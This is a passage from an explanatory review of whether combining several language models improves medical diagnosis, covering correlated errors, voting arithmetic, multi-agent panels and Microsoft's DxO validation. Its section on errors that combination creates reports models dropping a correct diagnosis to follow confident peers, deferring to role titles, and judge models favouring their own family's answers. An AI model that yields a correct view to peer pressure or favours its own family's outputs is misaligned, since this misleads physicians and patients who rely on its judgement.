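If three models are each wrong 20% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is wrong in 10.4% of cases. Exactly two models are wrong in 9.6% of cases (3 × 0.2² × 0.8), and all three are wrong in 0.8% (0.2³). All three are right in 51.2%, so only about 1.5% of unanimous answers are wrong.

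Now suppose that all three models are wrong in the same 15% of cases, perhaps because the notes omit the decisive finding. Each model is still wrong 20% of the time overall, so it errs in about 5.9% of the remaining cases, and we assume those errors are independent. The majority is then wrong in about 16% of all cases, and about 17% of unanimous answers are wrong. The table also includes a milder version, in which all three models are wrong in the same 9% of cases.

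| Cases that defeat all three models | Correlation *r* between two models | Wrong majority | Unanimous answer | Unanimous answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10% | 52% | 1.5% |
| 9% | 0.40 | 13% | 71% | 13% |
| 15% | 0.71 | 16% | 86% | 17% |

The vote is wrong less often than a single model in every row, since a single model is wrong 20% of the time. But agreement becomes much less informative as the models' errors become more correlated. If the errors were independent, a physician could treat a unanimous answer as close to certain, but with a correlation of 0.40, roughly one unanimous answer in eight is wrong, which is not much better than asking one model. Unanimous answers also become more common as the correlation rises, so the screen looks more reassuring even though agreement is less reliable.

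These figures assume that wrong models all give the same wrong answer. This is always true for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a fracture. In open diagnosis, two wrong models may name different diseases, which leaves no majority and gives the tool a reason to flag the case, so the figures make voting look somewhat worse than it is. For example, if two wrong models gave the same answer 60% of the time, the 9.6% of cases with exactly two wrong models would split into 5.8% with a false majority and 3.8% with three different answers.

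### How independent the errors are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, ran the largest test of whether models make errors independently. One dataset, from Stanford's HELM leaderboard, contained 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option general-knowledge questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, against about 13% by chance.

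Two models' wrong answers matched more often when the models came from the same company, but only by about two percentage points on HELM, compared with almost seven on the second leaderboard. In both datasets, the more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even if they came from different companies. A hospital that picks the best model from each of three vendors may therefore end up with models that tend to make the same mistakes.

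Kim and colleagues' 60% is how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. It is not the *r* in the formula, and it doesn't measure how often two models fail on the same question. Two models could rarely fail together and still choose the same wrong option every time they did.

Kohli measured *r* directly. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of effective votes:

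effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) · *r*)

Here *k* is the number of models. Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and three to about 1.7. Adding more models with the same correlation could not bring the total above 2.6.

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but they would have been right 99.99% of the time if their errors had been independent. Their accuracy when they agreed was still higher than the panel's overall accuracy of 72%. The test somewhat exaggerates shared error, because it treated the answer chosen by most of 100 people as correct. People disagreed about many of the sentences, so some of the models' "errors" were defensible readings.

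Faulty answer keys cause a similar problem. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, compared 37 models on a test of more than 12,000 questions and found that every pair shared more wrong answers than chance would produce. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same option that the key marked wrong. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Tests of medical AI can have the same fault, because the diagnosis on file is sometimes mistaken. But Bradley found that such questions were exceptional, so they cannot explain the overall pattern.

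Newer models from different vendors also show signs of sharing errors. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed 14 questions and gave the same wrong answer to ten of them (71%), compared with the 38% expected from each model's general preference for certain options. The result for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar. GPT-4.1 and the largest Claude model, Opus 4.7, gave the same wrong answer to six of the 12 questions they both missed, which could be chance. The models also tended to repeat these shared wrong answers when Ding asked again, so a tool that took consistency as a sign of confidence would have accepted them. The audit shows that models from different vendors can share confident errors, but with only 12 to 15 jointly missed questions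 per pair, it gives only a rough idea of how often.

All seven systems tested by Sharma and colleagues failed the same 11 of 32 hard medical cases, and the researchers conclude that a second vendor is rarely an independent check. But the systems failed 79% of the cases on average, and seven fully independent systems with that failure rate would all have failed about six of the same cases. The high failure rate alone therefore explains roughly half of the overlap. The rest points to shared weaknesses, as does the systems' tendency to choose the same wrong options.

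Siam, Faruk and colleagues (2025), in *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested whether agreement between models predicts a correct reading. GPT-4 was right on 62.8% of 234 chest X-rays and Claude on 76.9%. The two models agreed on 170, and 77.6% of those shared readings were right, barely more than Claude alone. If their errors had been independent, about 85% would have been right. The models are old and the study is small. In a second experiment, consensus accuracy reached 91.3%, but the researchers had written the accompanying clinical notes from the answer labels, so that figure is not evidence that combining models helps.

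Repeated runs of one model have the same weakness. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gave each run a different strategy for competition mathematics, such as working backwards from the goal, but this did not remove the weakness. The result suggests that single-model panels may have it too, since their roles differ only in their instructions. However, a diagnostic panel can also ask for new information about the patient, which a mathematics problem does not allow.

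### Choosing models that differ

Choosing models from different companies is a poor way to reduce the overlap in their errors. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, choosing models from different families reliably lowered the correlation but barely changed how often both models accepted a false statement. That rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Both terms in the formula depend on the models' error rates, so a second model that is more different but less accurate can leave the overlap unchanged.

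Choosing models by measured differences works better than choosing them by vendor. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models selected for measured diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups' majority votes gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. Most reductions were small, such as 0.9 per 100 questions on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. The largest was 4.3 per 100, on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. On that test, the diverse groups also failed to reach a majority on 5.5 more questions per 100 and gave slightly fewer correct answers. That trade-off may suit a diagnostic tool, because a case without a majority can go to a physician with a warning.

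### Whether the merging step keeps the right answer

Even when one model has the right answer, the merging step may not select it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an example from outside medicine. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The weaker models had outvoted the best one, and when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

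In medicine too, when one system is wrong, another may have the right answer. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of a commercial product in primary care, reports that in 19 of the 27 cases where the product's leading diagnosis was wrong, at least one general-purpose model had it right, so the systems' errors were far from identical. But a merging step would have to choose among the answers without knowing the correct diagnosis, which the researchers already had.

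The accuracy of a tool that selects among its models' answers is also limited to the share of cases that at least one model gets right. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) estimated this limit for two subjects. On a set of mathematics problems, all 17 models failed on 5.2% of the problems, so no vote or router could have scored above 94.8%. On graduate-level science questions, at least one of the 52 models correctly answered each of the 130 questions that all of them had attempted. A developer cannot calculate how often every model fails from the correlations between pairs of models, and so has to count those cases directly.

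Errors that all the models share limit even a very cautious merging rule. Suppose each model in the chest pain tool misses 20% of dissections. If the misses are independent, a majority vote misses 10.4% of dissections, and a rule that warns whenever any model mentions dissection misses only 0.8%. If all three models miss the same 15% of dissections and their other misses are independent, the vote misses about 16% and the warning rule still misses 15%.

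The warning rule also produces false warnings. If each model wrongly suggests dissection in 5% of patients who do not have it, and the models make these errors independently, the tool will give a warning for about 14% of those patients. Many would then have an unnecessary scan. That may well be acceptable for a disease as dangerous as dissection. For a mild condition, a majority vote might be better, so one tool may need different rules for different diseases.

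### Clinical experiments that favour combination

The evidence so far comes mostly from test questions outside medicine. Two clinical experiments had more encouraging results, and both let the models read one another's answers instead of only counting their votes.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?*, set up a discussion among three "doctors" and a supervisor. The doctors spoke in turn, each ending with a ranked list of diagnoses. The supervisor gave feedback and wrote the final list once it judged that the discussion had settled. The mixed team's doctors were OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each single-vendor team used one of these models for all three doctors. Every doctor had the same instructions, so any difference between the teams should come from the models.

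On 498 rare-disease cases, the mixed team ranked the right disease first 39.3% of the time, compared with 37.6% for Gemini alone and 36.6% for the best single-vendor team. The mixed team had the right disease in its top ten in 61.4% of cases, compared with 57.1% for the best single-vendor team, a wider gap than for first place. Yuan and colleagues also tested the teams on 165 complex case reports from medical journals. The mixed team ranked the right diagnosis first in 36.4% of these and the all-OpenAI team in 35.8%, a difference of one case.

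Teams built from a single model did not always beat that model alone. Gemini did worse on two of the three rare-disease collections when it discussed the cases with copies of itself than it did alone. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the copies reinforced each other's mistakes, and they attribute the mixed team's advantage to its use of models from different vendors.

The main experiment did not cleanly compare single-vendor teams with mixed ones. The supervisor was always o4-mini, so the "single-vendor" Gemini and Claude teams used models from two companies. The researchers also tried other supervisors on the smallest collection, which has 40 cases. With a supervisor from the same company as the doctor models, the OpenAI team ranked the right disease first in six cases, the Claude team in 11 and the Gemini team in 13. The mixed team did so in 16 or 17, depending on its supervisor. These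 results support vendor diversity, but the mixed team led the Gemini team by only three or four cases.

A mixed team can help when one model misses a diagnosis but can rank it highly after a different model suggests it. In one case, the patient had a small jaw, a cleft palate and an abnormal rib cage. OpenAI's model missed the rare syndrome responsible, and a discussion among three copies of it never mentioned the syndrome. In the mixed team, Gemini listed the syndrome because it explained the abnormal ribs. OpenAI's model then ranked it first on its next turn, and all the models in the team agreed on it.

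*Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested a more formal procedure on 100 invented eye cases. Four models from different companies answered independently. Each then ranked all four answers without seeing which model had written them, and one model, acting as chair, wrote the final answer from the answers and reviews. The researchers built three such councils and compared each with the average of its members.

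| Council | Correct diagnosis, members' average → council | Potentially harmful answer, members' average → council |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship commercial models | 90.8% → 95.0% | 22.5% → 10.0% |
| Faster commercial models | 86.5% → 96.0% | 31.8% → 16.0% |
| Open models | 83.2% → 91.0% | 38.5% → 22.0% |

Halving the rate of harmful answers would matter a great deal if it held up in practice. Answers whose only fault was an omission fell from about 14% of all answers with single models to about 10% with councils. Other harms fell faster, so omissions made up a larger share of harmful answers, 60% for councils compared with 45% for single models. A language model graded the answers, and a second one gave different rates but the same overall result.

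Comparison with the average member is a weak test, however. GPT-5.2, a member of the council of faster models, gave harmful answers in 9% of cases, compared with 16% for the council. A hospital with access to GPT-5.2 would have done better on this measure by using it alone. Misaghi and colleagues suggest that weaker models may dilute a strong model's answer. They recommend councils mainly for hospitals that must rely on cheaper or open models.

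### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies counted different things. Kim and colleagues examined questions that both models got wrong, but a second model can correct the first only on cases that it gets right and the first gets wrong. Their 60% figure therefore does not rule out the gains that Yuan and colleagues found, since two models can give the same wrong answer to most of the questions they both miss and still each diagnose rare diseases that the other misses.

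The tasks also differ. A multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong options, often written to be tempting, so models that answer incorrectly are likely to pick the same one. Open diagnosis has thousands of possible answers, and the final list can include several. Yuan and colleagues saw their largest gains where the models solved different cases, and almost no gain over the best single model where they solved mostly the same ones.

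The studies also used different baselines. Kohli compared the panel with its best member and found no real benefit, while Misaghi and colleagues compared councils with the average member and found a large one. Both results can hold for the same models. In the table of three models, the vote always beats the average, even with strongly correlated errors. For a hospital, the comparison with the best member matters more, because buying that model alone is the cheaper alternative. But the hospital has to know in advance which model is best, and that can depend on the cases. Among the models that Yuan and colleagues tested alone, Gemini did best on the rare diseases and OpenAI's o4-mini did best on the journal cases.

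The merging step also differs. In a vote, two matching wrong answers always beat a lone correct one, while the participants in a discussion, or a chair, can recognise that the lone answer explains more of the findings. This could account for some of the clinical gains, but neither experiment can confirm it, because Yuan and colleagues did not run a simple vote on their cases and Misaghi and colleagues had no council made up of a single model.

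Combining models probably removes some diagnostic errors, especially when the models contain different knowledge and none is clearly the best. The clinical experiments do not show that agreement among models is strong evidence that an answer is correct, and the studies of shared errors give good reason to think it is not. A developer who wants to market unanimous answers as near-certain would need to show how often they are wrong on cases like the hospital's own.

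### Errors that combination creates

Combining models also introduces failures that a single model cannot have. For example, a model may abandon a correct answer because the others sound confident. In another of Yuan and colleagues' cases, a patient had stretch marks, raised blood fats and failing kidneys. OpenAI's model opened the discussion with the right diagnosis, a scarring disease of the kidney's filters, at the top of its list. Gemini ranked it sixth, Claude left it out, and on its second turn OpenAI's model left it out too. The team settled on a disorder of body fat, although OpenAI's model had been right when working alone.

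In the chest pain case, a discussion could therefore have done more damage than the vote, which at least left "aortic dissection" in the log. If the three models had discussed the case, the third might have changed its answer after receiving two confident arguments for a heart attack. A physician who checked the vote would then have seen a unanimous result. An orchestrator can guard against this by storing every model's answer before any model sees another's, as the ophthalmology councils did.

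In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran six designs for medical AI teams on 14,400 test cases and had another language model check each step for ten kinds of failure. In 5.1% of cases, a correct minority view appeared but the system kept the wrong majority answer. The rate was just under 4% in the first round and between 17% and 19% in later rounds. Part of this rise is probably because easy cases tend to finish early, leaving harder ones for later rounds. Still, it suggests that more rounds of discussion do not prevent a correct minority view from being overruled.

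In a check against physicians on 400 examples, the auditing model raised 48 false alarms and missed six real failures, so the true failure rates may be lower. In 98.4% of cases, at least one participant repeated an earlier view instead of going back to the evidence. This does no harm when the view is correct, but it means that a second round of agreement usually adds nothing to the first, and a physician should not count it as another opinion.

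An early mistake can also spread. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, a participant looking at a pathology image picked the right option but described a label as a surgical clamp. The others built on this error, and the team unanimously chose a wrong answer. Unsupported observations of this kind appeared in 16.6% of cases.

This could easily happen to the man with chest pain. To save money, a developer might have one model summarise the nurse's notes and send only the summary to the other two. If the summary left out the words about his back, neither model would receive the clue to dissection, even if the models came from different companies. Sending the original notes to every model avoids this particular failure at modest cost.

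Role names can also distort the result. In 28.8% of the audited cases, a system gave weight to a participant's title without checking the evidence. In one case, two specialists kept the same answer about a pelvic scan, but the merging model instead adopted the answer of the participant labelled "Radiology". When the same model plays every role, such a title adds no expertise. A chest pain tool with a "cardiologist" role might favour a diagnosis of heart attack merely because of the role's title.

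When the merging step is itself a language model, it may favour answers from models in its own family. This can happen through shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a model that grades others against its own answers gives them credit for mistakes it shares, and that models from the grader's company sometimes gained the most. Hiding which model wrote each answer would not prevent this, because the grader would still give credit to answers that match its own.

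Evidence is mixed on whether models favour their own family's answers for reasons beyond shared mistakes. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that models judging image descriptions tended to score their own too highly, and found signs of a similar preference among related models. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two of three judges favoured their own family by 3.8% and 2.6%, while the third marked its own family down by 2.8%. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that in all such measurements, a judge may prefer its family's answers because they really are better.

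*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 grade answers to clinical cases and found no systematic preference for their own answers. Family bias is therefore probably a smaller danger in a diagnostic tool than lost minority answers or a bad summary. It is also easy to test for. If the chest pain tool's merging model came from the same vendor as one of the two models that answered "heart attack", the developer could rerun past cases with another vendor's merging model and count how many recommendations changed.

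## What validation has to show, and what the studies have shown

A company selling a tool like the one in the chest pain case will probably call it validated. That can mean at least four things: the tool gives correct answers on test cases, it gives correct answers for patients in the setting where a hospital means to use it, clinicians make better decisions with it than without it, or patients end up healthier because of it. Evidence for one claim does not establish the next, but people often confuse them. For example, a Korean news report (박, 2026, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*) described Microsoft's test of its Diagnostic Orchestrator (DxO) on 304 published cases as a "clinical validation", although no patient took part.

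### Four claims and the studies they need

| Claim | A study that can support it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate on test cases | The tool works through cases with known answers that its developers did not use to build it | Whether real patients resemble the cases |
| Accurate in the intended setting | The tool assesses all patients who arrive, or an unselected sample, without affecting their care, and researchers later establish the true diagnoses | Whether clinicians would act on the answers |
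| Improves clinicians' decisions | Chance determines which clinicians or visits get the tool, and reviewers judge the decisions without knowing who had it | Whether the better decisions change what happens to patients |
| Improves patients' health | Chance determines who receives care with the tool, and researchers count recoveries, complications and deaths | Whether the result holds in other hospitals |

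Suppose the chest pain tool recognises aortic dissection in nine out of ten published cases. People write up cases after they know the diagnosis, so they include the decisive clue. A nurse on a night shift may leave it out, so the tool could do worse in the emergency department. Even if it did equally well there, it would change nothing for patients whose physicians would have ordered the scan anyway, and an earlier scan would save other patients' lives only if a surgeon could operate in time.

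Studies have to assign the tool at random because clinicians who volunteer for new software may differ from those who don't. They may be more careful, for example, and would then make fewer errors with or without it. Researchers often randomise clinicians or whole clinics instead of patients, because a physician who learns something from the tool will also use it on patients in the control group, which would hide part of the tool's effect.

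When a disease is rare, measuring a tool's accuracy in the intended setting takes many patients. If a tool detects all of the first 30 dissections, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. (With no failures in *n* cases, the upper limit of the usual 95% confidence interval is roughly 3/*n*.) If one chest pain patient in a thousand had a dissection, the department would need about 30,000 such patients to find 30 dissections. This is one reason developers use published cases, in which every patient has a condition worth diagnosing.

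### Microsoft's results in *Science*

The best-known results in this field come from DxO, in which one language model simulates a panel of five doctors. Antipov (2026), in *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов*, reports the main figures from the October 2026 paper. Running on GPT-5, DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of the 304 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians who could use reference works and the internet got 36.1% right, and those who could not got 22.3%. On a second set, which the researchers built from the records of 325 patients admitted to hospital through emergency departments, DxO scored 80.3% and physicians 46.8%.

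These are strong results for accuracy on test cases. The emergency set is also somewhat closer to a setting where such a tool is meant to be used, because its cases come from ordinary admissions rather than from a journal that chose them for their difficulty. But DxO still worked in a text simulation, and the set contains only people ill enough for a hospital to admit. It would include the man with chest pain but not the twenty people with acid reflux or a strained muscle who went home the same night.

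The gatekeeper, the language model that releases findings in the simulation, also had access to the final diagnosis. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies for the 2025 preprint by Nori and colleagues. They flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and judged that none had revealed the diagnosis.

So the gatekeeper probably did not leak answers, but it was an unusually good source of information. It responded to every DxO question in clinical language, whereas a real patient may forget the name of a medicine or be too breathless to talk. The results it made up for missing tests also had to fit the rest of the case, so an unnecessary test was presumably less likely to produce a misleading abnormality than in a hospital.

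A simulator can also affect how long a model keeps asking questions, so a good score partly reflects the simulation. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Case Mix and Protocol Constraints in Diagnostic Language Model Conversations*, studied conversations from another simulated test, which used 957 case reports. They point out that when a model stops asking questions depends on the model, on what the simulator returns and on the rules of the exchange, and that overall scores make these influences hard to separate.

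The language model that graded the diagnoses seems to have been a reliable judge. It scored each diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as correct, meaning that any error would leave treatment largely unchanged. In the preprint, physicians independently graded 56 of DxO's diagnoses and 56 of the human participants'. They disagreed with the judge on five of the 112, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict.

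### Who the physicians were

The preprint gives the fullest account of the human comparison. Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians in the United States and Britain, 17 in primary care and four in general hospital medicine, with a median of 12 years' experience. The physicians questioned the same gatekeeper through a chat window and averaged 11.8 minutes per case. They got 19.9% of cases right on average, and the best physician got 41%.

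The physicians worked on only the 56 most recent cases, while the main AI scores cover all 304. The AI systems tended to score higher on those 56 than on the full set, so using the full-set scores in the comparison does not favor the AI. The team also kept the 56 cases hidden until the design was final, which guards against tuning the tool to the test.

Most of the 56 cases appeared after the tested models' training data ended, so those models could not have memorised them. This safeguard is probably weaker for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026 and may well have trained on later material. Memorisation is unlikely to explain much of the result, though, because GPT-5.5 on its own did worse on the hard cases than the older GPT-5.

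The preprint's ban on reference works was a more serious handicap for the physicians. Nori and colleagues imposed it because a quick search could have found the published case, but doctors look things up in practice. In the *Science* paper, physicians with references did much better than those without, and DxO's lead shrank from about 61 percentage points to 47.

Both versions tested doctors working alone, but a generalist who met one of these patients would normally call a specialist. EconoTimes notes that the study included no specialist teams, and Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether such a system should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team. The answer depends on where the tool would be used. A large teaching hospital has the specialists, so 36% is a poor estimate of how often it would solve such a case. A lone generalist is a fair comparison for a remote clinic,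 which is the situation Microsoft stresses. In *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health work, calls the growing gap between the demand for medical expertise and its supply the biggest problem in care.

The *Science* paper's 15 authors all work for Microsoft and own shares in it. According to Antipov, nobody had independently repeated the results by late October. 박 reports that Microsoft plans to give researchers the code for the evaluation and the cost estimates, so other teams should be able to try.

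### How much the panel added

In the *Science* study, GPT-5 with a simple prompt and no panel scored 78.9% on the hard cases. The panel therefore added 4.3 percentage points, or about 13 of the 304 cases. GPT-5 alone accounts for roughly nine tenths of DxO's lead over physicians with references.

The panel had a larger effect on the cost of the tests. The table gives results from both versions of the study on the 304 hard cases. The cost for GPT-5 alone comes from Begeek, and the other 2026 figures come from Antipov.

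| System | Correct | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| **2025 preprint, using o3** | | |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| DxO with a spending limit | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| DxO without a limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| DxO ensemble (several panels) | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| ***Science*, 2026, using GPT-5** | | |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | about $8,400 |
| DxO with a tight spending limit | 79.6% | $1,303 |
| DxO with a looser limit | 80.9% | $2,241 |
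| DxO without a limit | 83.2% | $5,431 |

With the tight limit, DxO spent about a sixth as much as GPT-5 alone and was at least as accurate. In the preprint, DxO's lower cost compared with o3 alone was statistically significant, but its higher accuracy without a limit was not. Only the ensemble was significantly more accurate than o3. The physicians in the *Science* study spent about $4,725 per case on tests, so DxO spent more than they did unless it had a limit.

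These are list prices in a simulation, and Nori and colleagues treat them as rough approximations. The prices leave out the time a physician needs to report a scan, the patient's travel and the risk of the test. The comparison between the systems is more trustworthy than the dollar amounts, because the same price list applied to all of them.

The panel improves some models more than others. It raised Google's smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46.4% to almost 69%, and GPT-5.5 from about 72% to almost 87%. In the preprint, the average gain across models from several companies was 11 percentage points. Nori and colleagues think the roles give weaker models a structure for medical reasoning that they otherwise lack.

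On the emergency cases, however, Begeek reports that the panel made almost no difference to accuracy or cost, including with GPT-5.5. This is the study's most relevant comparison for an emergency department, and it suggests that a good model with a short prompt would have done about as well on patients like these as a panel with assigned roles and debate.

### False alarms and patients who are not ill

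Nori and colleagues acknowledge in their preprint that the 304 cases include no patients who were healthy or had a harmless condition. They therefore could not measure how often the tool produces false positives, where it finds a disease that the patient does not have. A system that always suspected something serious would have lost no marks for doing so. They also do not know whether the gains on hard cases carry over to everyday ones.

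An example with a rare disease shows how much this leaves out. Suppose 1,000 people come to an emergency department with chest pain, and ten of them (1%) have a certain dangerous disease. A tool detects 80% of those who have the disease but also raises a false alarm for 10% of those who don't.

- Of the ten patients with the disease, the tool finds eight and misses two.
- Of the 990 without it, the tool raises an alarm for 99.
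- That makes 107 alarms, of which eight are right, or about 7.5%.

The tool may still be useful. Before it ran, each patient had a 1 in 100 chance of having the disease. After an alarm the chance is about 1 in 13, and without an alarm it is about 1 in 450. If the disease kills quickly and the scan is fairly safe, finding eight patients may justify 99 unnecessary scans. It probably would not justify 99 unnecessary biopsies.

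Overall accuracy is almost useless to a hospital for judging this tool. The tool is right about 899 of the 1,000 patients, or 90%, but one that never raised an alarm would be right about 990 and miss every patient it was meant to find.

The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common the disease is among the patients tested. If half of them had the disease, the same tool would raise 450 alarms per 1,000 patients, and 400 of those (89%) would be correct. A developer who tests on cases in which the disease is common can truthfully report 89%, while a hospital where the disease is rare will see a figure closer to 7.5%.

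Making the tool more sensitive would barely help. Even if it found all ten patients, only ten of 109 alarms would be correct. Cutting the false-positive rate from 10% to 1% would leave about 18 alarms, eight of them correct. So for a rare disease a hospital needs to know the false-positive rate precisely, and that rate can't be measured on a set of cases without healthy patients.

Sharma and colleagues and Handler and colleagues both found that models suspected or named a disease too readily, which gives some reason to expect the rate to be high. Neither study gives a rate for an emergency department.

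### Why tests of the component models are not enough

The DxO results are a good argument for testing the chest pain tool as a whole, even if a vendor suggests relying on the published results for each of its three models. On the hard cases, GPT-5 scored 78.9% alone and GPT-5.5 about 72%, but inside DxO, GPT-5.5 scored almost 87% and GPT-5 83.2%. A hospital that chose its model from the separate scores would have ended up with the less accurate tool.

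The merging rule can matter more than the model. The table covers 1,000 patients, ten of whom have a dissection. It uses the error rates assumed earlier for the chest pain tool, where each model, independently of the others, finds 80% of dissections and wrongly suggests a dissection in 5% of other patients.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Dissections found | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
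| One model, used alone | 8 of 10 | about 50 | 14% |
| At least two of three models agree | about 9 of 10 | about 7 | 55% |
| Any of the three mentions dissection | almost 10 of 10 | about 141 | 7% |

The models in all three rows have identical test results, but more than half of the alarms are right under one rule and about one in 15 under another. Testing a single model could not have revealed this difference, and nobody can calculate it from the models' separate scores, because real models' errors are correlated. Someone has to run the complete configuration on suitable patients and count how many alarms are right.

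The same reasoning applies to the prompts, any summary one model writes for the others, and the screen that shows the physician the result. DxO's results, which come from a single-model panel, may therefore give a hospital a reason to test the chest pain tool, but they cannot replace that test.

### Real emergency records

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, published in *Science* in April 2026, came closer to practice. Peter Brodeur and colleagues from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave a preview version of OpenAI's o1 language model only the written records of patients treated in the hospital's emergency department (Smithsonian Magazine's *AI outperformed doctors at diagnosing real-world ER patients in a new study*).

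According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), researchers asked the model for a diagnosis at three points, from triage, when little information was available, to admission. EMARKETER's *OpenAI vs. doctors study tests limits of marketing diagnostic AI* reports that two doctors diagnosed the same patients and two others graded the answers. The graders could not tell which answers came from the model.

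At triage, the model gave the exact or nearly exact diagnosis in 51 of 76 cases (67.1%), compared with 42 (55.3%) and 38 (50.0%) for the two attending physicians (Particle.news' *OpenAI's Reasoning Model Outperforms Doctors on Text-Based Diagnoses, Science Study Finds*). Because the sample is small, the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 78%, and two doctors cannot represent emergency physicians in general.

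The study is still evidence of accuracy in an intended setting, which the 304 journal cases are not, because nobody had tidied these records for teaching. That evidence is limited to text, one hospital and patients who were apparently all ill enough to stay. The model is now old, and a current one would probably do better. The study tested only one model's answers, and the treating doctors did not have them, so it cannot show whether reading them would have changed anyone's treatment.

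Brodeur and colleagues also tested the model on 143 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the journal that supplied DxO's hard cases. The model's list of diagnoses included the correct one in 78.3% of them. DxO's 83.2% came from a considerably different task. Nori and colleagues point out that an earlier version of Brodeur's study presented the case information all at once and accepted a list of diagnoses. DxO had to ask for each finding and could name only one disease.

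Brodeur said that the team was "in no way" advocating that AI was ready to replace physicians, and the paper calls for prospective trials, which enrol patients and follow them forward in time (DHInsights' *AI vs. physicians* (2026)). A synopsis for clinicians, epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), suggests that advanced models may already give high-quality second opinions, especially early in care, but recommends treating them as an adjunct until such trials have results. That seems a fair reading of the accuracy results, though whether a second opinion helps depends on what the doctor does with it.

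### The planned study of DxO in Boston

Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess in which DxO's assessments should not affect patients' treatment. The study would test DxO's accuracy in the intended setting, but it would not test either of the claims about benefit.

Many people in a waiting room have nothing seriously wrong, so the study could provide the first measurement of DxO's false alarms. For that, the researchers will have to find out who was right when the tool and the physician disagree, for example by checking each patient's diagnosis a month later. If they counted only agreement with the physician, every case in which the tool was right and the physician wrong would be recorded as an error by the tool.

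Consent will also affect the result, because the patients who agree to take part will probably be less ill than average. A man with sudden, severe chest pain is unlikely to spend ten minutes answering a computer's questions, and the staff would not want him to. The study may therefore provide more evidence about harmless complaints than about emergencies.

Brodeur's study, Google's feasibility study of AMIE and now the trial of DxO are three of the efforts closest to practice, and all involve Beth Israel Deaconess, a large academic centre in Boston. Its notes are probably fuller than those of a small rural hospital. A tool that reads notes may well do worse where they are shorter, so good results in Boston would be a reason to repeat the study at other hospitals before relying on the results there.

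### General models against specialised products

For products a hospital can buy today, there are more comparisons of answers than studies of patient care. A *Nature Medicine* study published in June 2026 ranked three general-purpose models above OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, and it led to a dispute over commercial interests. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed the relevant interests as the journal required.

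In a similar comparison reported in a later preprint, OpenEvidence came out ahead. None of the preprint's authors are affiliated with the company, but OpenEvidence helped develop and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians who rated the answers. The physicians did not know which system had written each answer, which limits how far the payment could have influenced their ratings but does not remove the company's influence on the data collection.

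In Wu and colleagues' study of harmful advice, the specialised tools also did better. The findings may conflict partly because the studies used different kinds of questions. Searching guidelines before answering may help a product with questions about the recommended next step but add little on exam questions that a large model can already answer from memory.

All of this evidence concerns accuracy on test cases. Even if every study ranked the products in the same order, a hospital could not tell from that ranking which product would lead its doctors to make the fewest mistakes. A slightly less accurate product that shows its sources might help doctors more, because they can check those sources.

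### A second check in Nairobi clinics

Evidence about how a tool affects clinicians' decisions has to come from clinicians using it at work. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) provide some in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, a joint study by OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. The tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to review the clinician's notes during a visit. It showed a green, yellow or red signal for how serious a problem it found, and the clinician could ignore it.

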